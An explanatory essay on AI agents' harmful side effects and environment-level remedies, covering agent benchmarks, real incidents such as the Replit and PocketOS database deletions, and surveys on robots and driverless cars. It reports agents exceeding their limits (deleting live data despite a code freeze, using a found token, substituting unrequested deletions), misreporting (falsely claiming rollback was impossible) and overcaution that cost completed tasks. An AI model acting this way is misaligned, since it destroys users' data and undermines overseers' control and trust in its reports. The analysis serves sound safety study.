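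Brazilek and colleagues then increased the penalty for swerving. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17 percent of animals at a penalty of 1 and 38.7 percent at a penalty of 8. Terra still spared about 95 percent at the highest penalty, and GPT-5 mini showed no clear response to the increase. Sonnet's rate rose gradually, whereas an agent with a fixed limit on the penalty it would accept to spare an animal would switch from sparing all of them to sparing none at that limit. Some models ran over animals even when swerving carried no penalty. The models make each decision with no memory of earlier ones, which probably adds to the inconsistency.

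The remedies tested all changed the agent, either its instructions or how much it reasoned before deciding. Raising reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest cut the share of animals Haiku 4.5 ran over from 8.3 to 2.7 percent, and Sonnet 5's share from 20.3 to 10.2 percent. When the instructions included the treatment of animals in the team's score, both models tested, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, ran over fewer than 1 percent. This is like giving the box-pushing robot its missing penalty for dirty rugs. The effect of the vaguer appeal to morality depended heavily on the other instructions. Removing the original four points about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini's rate from 38.7 to about 4 percent.

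The appeal to morality also didn't stop any model from stealing the neighbour's corn. After the first delivery, fetching a load from the neighbour's field takes about 12 units of fuel, compared with 40 for the tractor's own field. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models stole because the game never stops to ask them about theft. But the models may also have stolen to save fuel, since the saving is about 28 units per load, far more than a swerve uses. The test can't separate the two explanations.

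Nobody tested changing the farm as a remedy. In about 22 percent of cases, the clear route was as short as the one through the animal, but the autopilot was set to take the route through the animal so that the model would face a decision. On a real farm, a better autopilot would prevent those deaths even if the model did nothing to protect animals.

### Favours that break someone else's code

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, who work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that belongs to Bob. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob can edit the file and often does so for her, although he gains nothing from it. The researchers call this a favour. In half the tasks of the main experiment, the obvious version of the change breaks a service that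 belongs to an absent team.

Zilberstein was one of the three researchers who defined avoidable side effects in 2022, and the new paper applies a similar distinction to favours. An opportunity for a favour is benign if no possible favour does harm, avoidable if some but not all do, and conflicting if all do. The researchers checked that every risky task in the experiment has a harmless solution, so all of these tasks fall in the avoidable category. For example, if Alice needs larger pages, Bob can raise the limit for everyone or add a separate setting for her service. The separate setting is harmless but takes a slightly more careful edit.

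The main experiment covered four models and 4,000 tasks. Bob did Alice a favour in 46.9 percent of them, and 43.7 percent of the favours on risky tasks harmed the absent team. That share was at most 1.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The researchers then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 risky tasks per condition. In the first condition, everyone lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. In the other two, automatic checks ran after each task and reported the errors before the next one. The simpler report named the files whose changes had caused the failures, and the detailed one also named the exact item. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

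| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 155 (77.5%) | 68 (43.9% of favours) | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 (70.5%) | 34 (24.1%) | 107 |
| Report naming files | 165 (82.5%) | 42 (25.5%) | 123 |
| Report naming the exact item | 174 (87.0%) | 36 (20.7%) | 138 |

The penalty and the detailed report prevented about the same amount of harm, but Alice got 31 more harmless favours with the report. Under the penalty, Bob sometimes refused or ignored changes that would have been safe. The penalty changes what the agents aim for, while the reports change the environment they work in. Other differences between the two conditions may also have affected the results. The penalised agents saw a running record of failed tests, and the agents with reports were told to take other teams' failures into account. Both remedies work only after something has broken.

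The experiment has a second side effect, bypassing the review, which is harder to avoid. With the reviewer away, Alice could finish only 12 of the 4,000 tasks without an unreviewed change by Bob, and those 12 relied on workarounds that the tests failed to catch. Bypassing the review was therefore practically unavoidable if her task was to get done. When the researchers told the agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed, the favours stopped, but Alice completed none of her tasks. When they kept the reviewer available instead, the favours also stopped, and her success rate rose from 54 to 93 percent over 100 tasks. This is what the 2022 rule predicts, although the simulated reviewer never approves a harmful change and a real one sometimes would.

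### The price of a question

In office work, an agent can often avoid harm by asking first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models once on each of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the agent changed something the user had not authorised. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as one to forward Alice's email about a plan when she had sent two with the same subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, and asking counted as success, but they acted without asking in 38.8 percent of these runs.

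A stricter instruction to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of this drop probably comes from the test itself, because it doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation. A real user could reply, and the agent would then finish the task a little later.

An agent can sometimes avoid harm just by checking before it acts. *AgentAbstain* reports that leading models, when asked to rebook a flight, cancelled the existing booking before discovering that no suitable alternative existed. If they had run one search first, the passenger would still have had a seat.

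Training can teach an agent to ask for confirmation before a destructive action, but the agent may not do the same with new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models in a simulated office with 18 tools. They call an action destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The agent must propose such an action and wait for confirmation. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 percent.

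The researchers then gave the model 547 tasks in a simulated online shop, with tools it had never seen. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds. The versions trained on correct examples made between 19 and 64, depending on the mix of examples. When told to buy something, they paid without asking for confirmation roughly half to two thirds of the time. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

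They also trained on harmful and wasteful tool calls directly, using 7,580 pairs that each set a good next step against a bad one. A control model received the same amount of extra training on good examples only. In the shop, the results were:

| Extra training | Unconfirmed destructive actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | 24 | 83.7% |
| Make bad steps less likely | 16 | 62.9% |
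| The same, with a limit on how far | 16 | 71.3% |
| Prefer the good step to the bad one | 5 | 67.1% |

Bad examples therefore made the model somewhat more cautious, but it completed far fewer tasks. The increase in caution is uncertain, since a repeat of the third method produced 53 unconfirmed actions instead of 16.

The obvious change to the environment is to label each tool with its effects. In one version of the training, the researchers added such labels and renamed some tools so that the model couldn't rely on their names. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. In a second paper, *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), they found that similar labels made no measurable difference to any of eight models without special training.

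The second paper also found a fault in a widely used test of tool calling. The simulated user in that test never answers, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file fails. In the test's basic category, 322 of 734 turns require a destructive action. A model can pass those turns only by acting without confirmation, so the test's design makes the unconfirmed action unavoidable. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, scores rose by up to four percentage points for models that asked questions, but almost no model asked for permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than 6 while confirming every such action with the user first. The user had usually requested the action, so asking again would often have been a formality.

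### Records better left unread

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) varied whether an agent should accept a loss. In 60 short stories, the agent can read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true.

In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon's head that somebody probably left behind, and the agent can go back and load it onto the van. If the agent first looks at a photo of the hall, it has a 70 percent chance of seeing the head still there, in which case it can no longer move the head. Looking at the photo therefore reduces the chance of success from 100 to 30 percent.

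In 30 stories, the best plan leaves such a record unread. In another 15, the agent needs to read a record but loses no useful option by doing so. In the last 15, reading a record also rules out a change, but the information is worth more than the lost option. The loss in the first group is avoidable, like breaking the vase, while the loss in the last group is necessary, like breaking eggs for an omelette. An exact calculation gives the best plan for every story, so Zhang could tell a necessary loss from a careless one.

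Over 20,520 runs, five models mostly read the records they needed, but several also read records they should have left alone. On the 30 stories with a trap, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4 percent of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 percent, GPT-6 Luna in 39 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 percent and GPT-4o mini in 72 percent. Adding a sentence to the rules saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of these mistakes for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Putting the same reminder under every record lowered the rate to 3 percent for Haiku, 6 percent for Luna and 1 percent for Sonnet, but GPT-4o mini didn't improve.

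The reminders may have worked better than Kovalenko and Redchych's labels because a bad read made the agent fail at its own goal, whereas an unconfirmed deletion usually did the agent no harm. Zhang's test is limited as evidence about side effects mainly because a bad read harms no one else. Zhang also didn't test putting the reminder under every record in the stories where reading is worth the loss, so the reminder could discourage agents from reading records they need.

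### When no amount of checking is enough

Most of these tests measure whether an agent will take a harmless option when one exists, so they can't show whether it would choose the smallest harm, or stop, if every option did damage. Choudhury and colleagues defined conflicting favours but built no tasks around them, and *HarvestBench* never places an animal in a fenced lane.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) comes closest to proving that some harm is unavoidable. In its scenario, an agent sends a request, such as a charge to a customer's card, and gets no reply. The request may have failed or may still be on its way. The agent checks the account and finds no charge, but if it sends the request again and the first one then arrives, the customer pays twice.

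Li proves that checking the account can't solve this. Suppose the agent always finishes its task within time T after the missing reply, and new charges take time λ to appear in the account. If the first request failed, the agent has to send another. If the first request is merely delayed by more than T + λ, the agent sees exactly the same things before it resends, so it resends in that case too and charges the customer twice. If the delay has a guaranteed maximum, the agent can avoid the double charge by waiting that long plus λ and then checking the account before it resends.

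Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for payments, email, software releases and similar work. When an action's confirmation was lost but an immediate check could reveal what had happened, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs and weaker models in 18 percent. For the strongest models, the rate rose to 56 percent when the request was still on its way and 74 percent when the network delivered a single request twice. If a service has no protection against repeats, an agent can prevent that last kind of duplicate only by never sending the request, so the harm is unavoidable in the strict sense.

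The remedy is to change the service. The agent attaches a unique key to each request, and the service carries out only one request per key. When Li made every service accept keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. When very long delays were possible, even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than keys did. The agents still had to use the keys correctly, since every remaining duplicate involved an agent that left the key off its first attempt or changed it on a retry.

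## A coding agent that deleted live data

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database, which held a running application's real data. The user, Jason Lemkin, is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was testing Replit's service for building software from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a code freeze, and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. It ran commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

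The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He found that the rollback worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that rollbacks included database changes. The agent also said it had panicked when some queries came back empty, but its account of its own motives deserves little weight because it was so wrong about the rollback.

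None of Lemkin's requests required deleting those records, so the harm was avoidable. He had already tried the obvious way to change the agent's behavior, which was to tell it what not to do.

### A separate database

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback and add a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Each technical measure limited what the agent could reach or made its mistakes easier to undo, without changing the model.

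Until then, every Replit app had used a single database for both development and customer data, according to a company announcement listed by PulseAugur. That made changes simple, as Thom acknowledges in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, but an agent that could edit test data could also delete customers' records. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now edits only the development database. It can read an up-to-date copy of the live data but can't modify the live database.

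Why go to this trouble when a more careful agent would have been enough? Training lowers the probability of a deletion, but small probabilities add up. Suppose an agent deletes live data with probability p in each session, independently of the others. The chance that it does so at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent has a one in a thousand chance of deleting the data in each session, the chance of at least one deletion over 1,000 sessions is 63 percent. Training that makes deletions ten times rarer reduces this to 9.5 percent. If the agent has no means of deleting the data, the chance is zero, and it stays zero when the company switches to another model.

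A new model isn't always more careful than the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which a model has to complete a task without overwriting user changes and data that the testers put in its way. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, scored 0.73. The testers created these conflicts deliberately, so the scores don't show how often models overwrite data in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions such as deleting data. Better models help, but anyone who relied on the model alone would have been slightly less protected with Sol than with GPT-5.5.

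### A token with too much power

A separate test copy protects live data only if the agent has no other way to reach that data. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had such a copy in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test copy when it ran into a credential problem. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent decided by itself to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It used a token it had found, a stored key that lets programs give Railway commands. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

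The agent could have reported the credential problem and stopped, so this harm was avoidable too. But three features of the environment made the mistake much worse:

- The token gave access to the entire account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the case, concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.
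- Railway's programming interface, or API, deleted volumes at once. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.
- The backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to Crane's account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, so one command removed both.

Railway staff already knew that the website and the API handled deletions differently. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume deleted earlier that month, an employee told the customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

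Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data. It then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those made through the API, and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab writes that the issue therefore can't recur, but the change prevents only immediate, permanent loss. An agent with the same token could presumably still take a live database out of service, and the database's owner would have to notice within 48 hours to avoid losing the data.

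### Preventing a deletion or undoing it

Replit mainly made the deletion impossible, while Railway mainly made it reversible. Most of the changes in use do one or the other:

| Change | How it works | Effect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test copy | The agent works on a copy of the system | Prevents harm | A credential also opens the live system |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's token covers only certain places or actions | Prevents harm | A broader token is within reach |
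| Approval or automatic check | A person or program examines a command before it runs | Prevents some harm | The reviewer misses the mistake |
| Delayed deletion | The system keeps the data for a fixed time before erasing it | Makes harm reversible | Nobody notices in time |
| Backups and rollback | The system can restore an earlier state | Makes harm reversible | The copy is old, incomplete or deleted too |

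A delay or a backup leaves the deletion just as likely as before, but it reduces the damage. If L is the harm from losing the data permanently, D the harm from the disruption until somebody restores it, p the probability of a deletion and u the probability that the data can be restored, then:

expected harm = p × [D + (1 − u) × L]

Prevention lowers p, while backups and delays raise u. Suppose permanent loss is 100 times as bad as the disruption. With no way to restore the data, the expected harm is 101 × p × D. If restoring it works 99 times in 100, the expected harm falls to 2 × p × D. Prevention alone would have to make deletions about 50 times rarer to achieve the same reduction. But even a good backup can't remove the disruption, and PocketOS still had an outage although it got its data back.

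Backups are also less reliable than their owners expect. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season in October, a few weeks before its release, and the show couldn't air. A backup is safest where the agent's credentials don't work. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of fires and hardware failures, and it makes sense to keep similarly separate copies in case of agent mistakes.

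The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he had to find out for himself that it did. Whoever needs to undo an agent's mistake should be able to see what can be restored without asking that agent.

### Tasks that need the permission

Some tasks require changing live data. In a migration, for example, a developer changes the structure of a live database because a new version of the application needs another column or a different data type. The simplest change to the environment, taking away the agent's permission to change the database, would prevent accidents but also the migration. Data loss is still avoidable by definition, because a careful agent can complete many migrations without losing anything.

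Replit's solution is to let the agent prepare the migration but not carry it out. The agent changes the structure of the development database, and when the user publishes the app, a conventional program applies the same changes to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy and waits for approval.

This moves the remaining risk to the person who approves. If the agent has renamed a column, the user has to confirm the rename, or the migration drops the column's data. Someone who builds software by chatting with an agent may not understand the confirmation prompt. Abdelwahab notes that many people now use Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies far more than its designers planned for.

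Deletion can also be the task itself, in which case the agent's permission can at least be limited to the right targets. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. A permission covering only the three named machines would have allowed the requested deletions and blocked the substitution.

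When nobody can draw the line that precisely, a second person can check the work. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon disputes this account, saying that the interruption was brief and resulted from a misconfigured role, a mistake that could have happened with any tool or by hand. If Amazon is right, there is even more reason to control access, since the same control protects against careless people and careless agents. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

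An approval step built into the system is more dependable than an agent trained to ask. In OpenAI's tests of whether models seek confirmation while using a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for general confirmations. Replit's approval step doesn't depend on whether the agent asks, although a hurried user can still approve an action without checking it.

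### What restrictions cost

People switch off restrictions that get in their way. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run in a sandbox, which limits the files it can touch, or with full access. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes turning on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. About 240 gigabytes of the user's files then disappeared.

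Similar reports followed the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an investor who lost almost all the files on his Mac, and a developer whose live database the model emptied by running "destructive integration tests". Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said that most of the deletions occurred in full-access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review. He said the model tried to change HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

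OpenAI changed the software around the model. According to Renascence, which summarises a report by The Decoder, Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and users can no longer enter full-access mode by accident. The target check barely inconveniences users, so they have little reason to disable it. Users who deliberately choose full access still lose the sandbox's protection.

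There are few published measurements of how much such restrictions hinder agents. The office tests described earlier measured how much telling an agent to confirm before acting hinders it, but that instruction changes the agent, not its permissions. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those prompts, partly to give the model more autonomy. On the combined measure, which also requires the task to be done correctly, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.44. Sol therefore failed the task nearly half the time even when it left the user's data intact. The test doesn't show how many of those failures were due to caution and how many to difficult tasks.

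The environment changes seem to have smaller drawbacks, but the evidence is anecdotal. Replit warns that publishing a database change may briefly take an app offline. Railway's 48-hour deletion delay confused at least one customer. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how the customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed that the commands had failed and kept repeating them.

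## Household robots and driverless cars in use

Replit and Railway could change their own systems for every customer at once, but cleaning robots and driverless cars work in homes and streets that their makers don't own. So environment shaping depends on whether households and cities will make the changes or would rather put up with the harm.

### What people say they would accept

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran two surveys, one about driving and one about an imaginary household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. They used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They gave 500 people a short questionnaire on their English and their familiarity with AI, then invited 300 of them to take the surveys. All 300 were over 30, an age group that earlier research had found less likely to game a survey. After discarding incomplete answers and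 any given in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses to each survey.

| | Household robot | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% (bumpy ride), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the effects continue | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would make a change | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
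| Of those, would pay for it | 64.39% ($10) | 62.04% ($50) |

Many people who would tolerate a side effect still mind it. About 77 percent would tolerate the wet wall, but only 52 percent said their trust in the robot was unaffected, so at least 24 percent would tolerate the water even though it lowered or might lower their trust. The answers also seem to depend on the wording. Only 66 percent rated their tolerance of the robot at 3 or higher, so at least one person in ten said they would tolerate the water but then chose a score below the midpoint.

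The researchers asked only people who had already agreed to the change whether they would pay for it. Of all participants, about 48 percent would buy the sheet, the only one of the two products that changes the surroundings, and about 57 percent would buy the sensor.

With 180 responses, random sampling error on these percentages is about 6 or 7 points either way. The choice of respondents and questions probably matters more. Paid online workers who passed a screening on AI may be more comfortable with gadgets than the average buyer. None of them owned the robot, had to live with a plastic sheet or paid $10, and people often agree to hypothetical purchases they wouldn't make. Sales of such sheets, or a check of the same homes a month later, would be better evidence.

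Every side effect in the survey affects the respondent, as the owner of the wall or the passenger in the car, so the survey doesn't measure whether a pedestrian would tolerate being splashed by someone else's car.

The survey responses also don't show that people prefer changing their surroundings to teaching the machine. In the slides *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, which count 183 valid responses instead of 180, Saisubramanian calls feedback the simplest way for users to help. Respondents were also generally willing to let the machine do its task less efficiently, for example by taking a longer route. They were more willing with the car, since human drivers also go out of their way to avoid a bumpy road.

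### Gulls and worn paint in Boston

In January 2017, nuTonomy began testing self-driving cars in Boston, with a safety driver on board, and soon had trouble with gulls. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*, which draws on a Boston Globe report, describes how the car ignored a single bird because it was small, but mistook a flock for one large object and slowed down until the birds flew away. The company hadn't run into gulls in its earlier tests in Singapore, so its engineers trained the software on images of them.

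The cars were electric and quiet, and some gulls stayed in the road even when the cars recognised them. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Quartz's *Seagulls*, the engineers programmed the cars to creep forward slightly to startle the birds.

The cars got past without anyone changing the street, so the delay was avoidable. But it was mainly a failure at the car's own task. Any side effect would have been the traffic waiting behind the car, and neither report gives figures for that. It was probably a small problem. *Quarterly AV Testing Report Second Quarter 2017* (nuTonomy, 2017) discusses bridges, double-parked trucks and jaywalkers, but not gulls.

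In other situations, a safety driver took over. nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report 1st Quarter 2018* (2018) lists flooded roads, some large snowbanks and police officers directing traffic among these cases. The company expected better software to handle all of them eventually.

Excessive caution can itself have side effects. BloombergNEF's *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You* quotes Karl Iagnemma, nuTonomy's chief executive, as saying that cars that drive very differently from everyone else will cause frustration at best and accidents at worst. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". One San Francisco resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed down at an intersection without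 fully stopping. She had mixed feelings, because she didn't want to be stuck behind a car that makes a complete stop on an empty street. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows why such a harm is difficult to fix by changing the car's policy. A rolling stop spares the driver behind a delay but may put a pedestrian at risk, and neither of them is Waymo's customer.

Boston also has an example of a change to the road. Optimus Ride, another company testing there, had trouble with lane markings worn away by winters and construction. Boston.com's *If self-driving cars want to transform cities* (2018) reports that, according to the company, the city repainted markings, which helped the cars judge their position. The company had also complained that worn markings made bicycle paths hard to see, which was confusing and potentially dangerous for cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers. The new paint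 could plausibly have reduced harm to them too, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Warehouses arranged for robots

Arguments for environment shaping often begin with the changes Amazon made to its warehouse layouts, skylights and air conditioning. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Amazon's changes as evidence that modest ones can substantially improve a robot's performance at its assigned task. They then go further and propose using similar changes to reduce side effects. Less glare helps a robot see where it is going, but it doesn't necessarily make the people nearby safer.

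A change that helps the robots could also injure people more often. Suppose robots make 1,000 trips an hour past a work area and one trip in 100,000 injures someone, which means one injury every 100 hours. If a better layout lets the robots make 1,200 trips an hour at the same risk per trip, there is an injury about every 83 hours. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's procedure would reject this change, because they call a change admissible only if harm doesn't rise. Applying that rule requires counting injuries as well as trips.

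Reports on warehouse work suggest that the harm to people is a separate problem. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes injuries, new kinds of strain and the unease of working close to half-ton machines that steer themselves. In Digital Commerce 360, a Bloomberg journalist who toured an Amazon warehouse found that robots did most of the work on three of the four main floors, and thought the place felt "truly built for machines, not people". Keeping the robots on their own floors should at least reduce collisions, but it does little to protect the backs of workers who pick items from the shelves the robots bring.

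Fences are a clearer case of a change that protects people. At the Amazon warehouse near Nashville that Fortune (2024) visited, robot arms worked in a fenced-off section. But Amazon also has a robot called Proteus that carries bins of packages and can work side by side with employees, according to Fortune (2025). Without a fence, safety depends much more on the robot's own behaviour. Injuries are a major concern for the company, according to the same article, especially after a Senate investigation in 2024. Finding out whether fences or better robots protect workers more would require injury rates from similar warehouses that use each, adjusted for how much work each warehouse does.

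### A highway lane for automated cars

Michigan has planned a larger change, a roughly 39-mile lane for connected and automated vehicles on Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Connected vehicles exchange data with the road or with each other. In 2020, the state chose Cavnue, a private company, to develop the lane, and the first three miles opened as a pilot in spring 2024. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project* describes flexible posts that separate the left lane from the others, and poles in the median with radars, sensors and radio equipment.

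Axios' *First look* (2024) reported that the equipment at first sent data on traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles to the state, and would send advice directly to vehicles only later. This could still reduce harm, including for human drivers, because road crews that learn of potholes sooner can fill them sooner.

The project's official aims include safety, better pavement, more public transport and getting the most out of automated vehicles. These aims may call for different designs. A lane that lets automated cars travel faster or closer together benefits their passengers, but it could increase or decrease the number of crashes involving other people.

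In May 2025, Cavnue (2025) announced that the Federal Highway Administration had found that the longer lane would have no significant environmental impact, which removed the main federal obstacle to developing the whole corridor. In July 2026, the state's project page still listed the first full segment as planned and gave December 2025 as the expected end of the pilot. Michigan's project therefore shows what a government is prepared to consider, but it can't yet show how such a road affects safety.

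### Who pays for the change

In the survey, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked whether users would buy the sheet if the manufacturer didn't provide it. Their shaping procedure also normally leaves the user to bear the cost of a change, and has no term for the manufacturer's costs. They rely on users because owners can't normally change a robot's model themselves, so the alternative may be to stop using the robot and send it back. Owners also know their homes better than the manufacturer does.

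But if users solve the problem, the manufacturer has less reason to. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots that spray walls, and it could stop the spraying with a $300,000 software update. Sheets for every home would cost $1 million, but the company saves $300,000 by leaving the problem to its customers. If they behave as the respondents said they would, about 48,000 households will spend a total of $480,000 on sheets, which is $180,000 more than the update would have cost, and the other 52,000 will still have wet walls.

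That argument works only for avoidable harm. If no update can stop the spraying, somebody has to lay a sheet, but someone else could pay for it. The manufacturer could put a sheet in the box. Buyers would still pay for it through the price, but every household would have one, and the company would have a reason to look for something cheaper. Buyers with tiled walls could fairly complain that they were paying for a sheet they don't need. The case for charging the owner is stronger when the harm depends heavily on the home, as with a rug that covers the whole floor, provided the manufacturer gave a clear warning before the sale.

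Changing public roads to suit driverless cars also affects people who will never ride in them. Kris Carter, who helped oversee Boston's testing programme, told Boston.com that the city was designing its streets for people, with priority for public transport, cyclists and pedestrians, and would not change that approach to suit a particular technology. He was happy to make changes that helped both people and automated cars. Protected bicycle lanes, for example, make cyclists safer and make it easier for an automated car to tell where they will be. Carter said left-turn signals would be "safer for any kind of driver, whether it's human or robot".

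A city could decide which street changes to fund by asking whether it would want them even without driverless cars. It would still want fresh road paint, bicycle lanes and turn signals, so spending public money on them seems reasonable. The cars' makers or operators should probably pay for equipment that only the cars can use.

Cavnue paid for the pilot of Michigan's automated-vehicle lane on I-94, according to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *MDOT and Cavnue CAV pilot project begins Aug 7 on westbound I-94* (2023). Axios describes Cavnue as a subsidiary of Alphabet's Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, and Alphabet is also the parent company of Waymo, so the money came from a group with an interest in automated driving. But the lane is an existing public one. It would be open to all cars at first, though the department's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* says the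 state may later restrict it to connected and automated vehicles. Drivers of older cars would then lose a lane, and no construction budget includes that loss.

Amazon avoids most of these disputes because it designs the robots, runs them and controls the buildings they work in. If moving an air-conditioning unit makes the robots faster, the same company pays for the work and gets the benefit. But a designer who counts only the company's losses would undervalue a fence, because injured employees also suffer pain and perhaps lost wages that the company never pays for.
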